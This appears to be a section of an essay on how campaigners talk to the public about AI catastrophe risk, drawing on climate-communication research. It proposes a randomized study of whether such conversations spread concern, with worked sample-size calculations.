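Some practitioners' advice agrees with the climate research. *How to be convincing when talking to people about existential threat* tells speakers to listen closely and answer the question the other person is asking. The pairs in McGrath's climate study also spent much of their time questioning each other. But the same guide assumes that a sceptical listener is missing some fact, and Wilson also blames scepticism on a lack of understanding. The experiments on scientific agreement give less reason to think that supplying a fact is enough.

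The most optimistic account comes from a volunteer who canvassed in New York in spring 2026 for Alex Bores, a candidate in a Democratic primary. In *Voters are surprisingly open to talking about AI risk*, the volunteer estimates that about 90% of voters stayed for the full conversation about AI. This is compatible with the finding that people rarely discuss climate change, because people may be willing to talk about a danger once a stranger raises it and still never raise it themselves.

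It is less clear what those voters thought they were discussing. A reader objected that most people take "loss of control" over AI to mean that companies, governments and employers control it and ordinary people don't. The canvasser replied that the aim was shared alarm, not agreement about the chance of extinction, and that telling people everyone will die soon would only discourage them. Soares gives nearly the opposite advice in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, arguing that people are ready to hear about the danger if speakers are blunt. Neither Soares nor the canvasser has compared the two approaches on similar listeners.

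Other campaigners find the conversations tiring. ControlAI warns its supporters that these conversations can be frustrating, and *Do not start arguments you cannot finish* describes feeling tired just from overhearing a newcomer raise familiar objections at a PauseAI meetup. Campaigners could measure whether their supporters keep having these conversations, as Dayton's team did for climate change.

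### A study that would test transfer

A researcher could reword the standard climate question and ask a panel, "How often do you discuss the risk of an AI catastrophe with your family and friends?", alongside the same question about AI in general. Short wording matters, because many people surveyed face to face for *101 Humans of New York on the Risks of AI* misunderstood a question about politicians who favour "limits on developing more powerful AI". Some seemed to remember only "more powerful AI", and people who hated AI said they would be less likely to vote for a politician who favoured these limits.

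The study would then go through these steps:

1. Each participant names a friend or relative who is willing to answer surveys too.
2. Both answer questions about how worried they are, what they think experts believe and how often they talk about AI catastrophe.
3. The researcher randomly chooses half of the participants and encourages them to discuss AI catastrophe with the person they named.
4. Everyone answers the same questions again a month later and six months later.

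Participants should name their listener before they are randomly assigned to a group. Otherwise, those encouraged to talk might pick someone who already agrees with them, and the researcher would have no similar listeners to compare.

To plan the size of the study, suppose that the effect is as large as the link in the 2015 climate panel between talking and later perceived agreement (β = 0.08). To get a significant result (at least 1.96 standard errors from zero) 80% of the time, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors away, which makes 2.8 in total. The standard error of a standardized coefficient is roughly 1 ÷ √n, where n is the number of people, so:

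0.08 × √n = 2.8

n = (2.8 ÷ 0.08)² = 35² = 1,225

If the two groups are equal in size, a β of 0.08 means their averages differ by 0.16 standard deviations. This is a realistic target for a single conversation. *Deep canvassing using AI* randomly assigned 1,111 Americans to talk with an AI about either immigration or a neutral subject. The immigration conversation changed attitudes by 0.13 to 0.15 standard deviations immediately afterwards.

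The researcher would need to recruit more than 1,225 people because some would not answer the later surveys. In the 2015 panel, 28% dropped out. At that rate, the study would need to start with about 1,700 people (1,225 ÷ 0.72). Dropout could also bias the result if listeners who disliked the conversation were more likely to leave.

It is a much bigger problem if people ignore the encouragement. If only half of the encouraged participants have the conversation, and nobody else does, the average difference between the groups halves. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. Participants in the other group who raise the subject anyway also weaken the comparison, because it depends on how much extra talking the encouragement produces.

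| Extra share who talk because of the encouragement | Needed at the end | Needed at the start, with 28% dropout |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,225 | about 1,700 |
| 50% | 4,900 | about 6,800 |
| 25% | 19,600 | about 27,200 |

Dayton's online course produced no detectable increase in climate conversations, so even 25% may be too optimistic an estimate for simply advising people to talk. Reminders or a payment for a scheduled call would probably work better, but the conversations would be less like spontaneous ones.

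The researcher could avoid much of this increase in sample size by having the control group also hold a conversation, on a different subject. *Can Deep Canvassing Promote Anti-Carceral Attitudes?* describes a randomized field experiment on criminal justice that used a placebo conversation in this way, so the design is workable. If participants learned their subject only once the call began, it could not affect who turned up. The researcher could then exclude the pairs in both groups who never spoke, and would again need about 1,225 completed pairs.

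Climate change would be the natural subject for the second group. Each group would be the control for the other, and the study would measure the effects of both kinds of conversation on similar people at the same time. Detecting a difference between the two effects would take a larger sample. If talking about AI had half the effect of talking about climate change (0.04 instead of 0.08), the researcher would need about 9,800 pairs (2 × (2.8 ÷ 0.04)²) to detect the difference, assuming the errors in the two estimates are independent.
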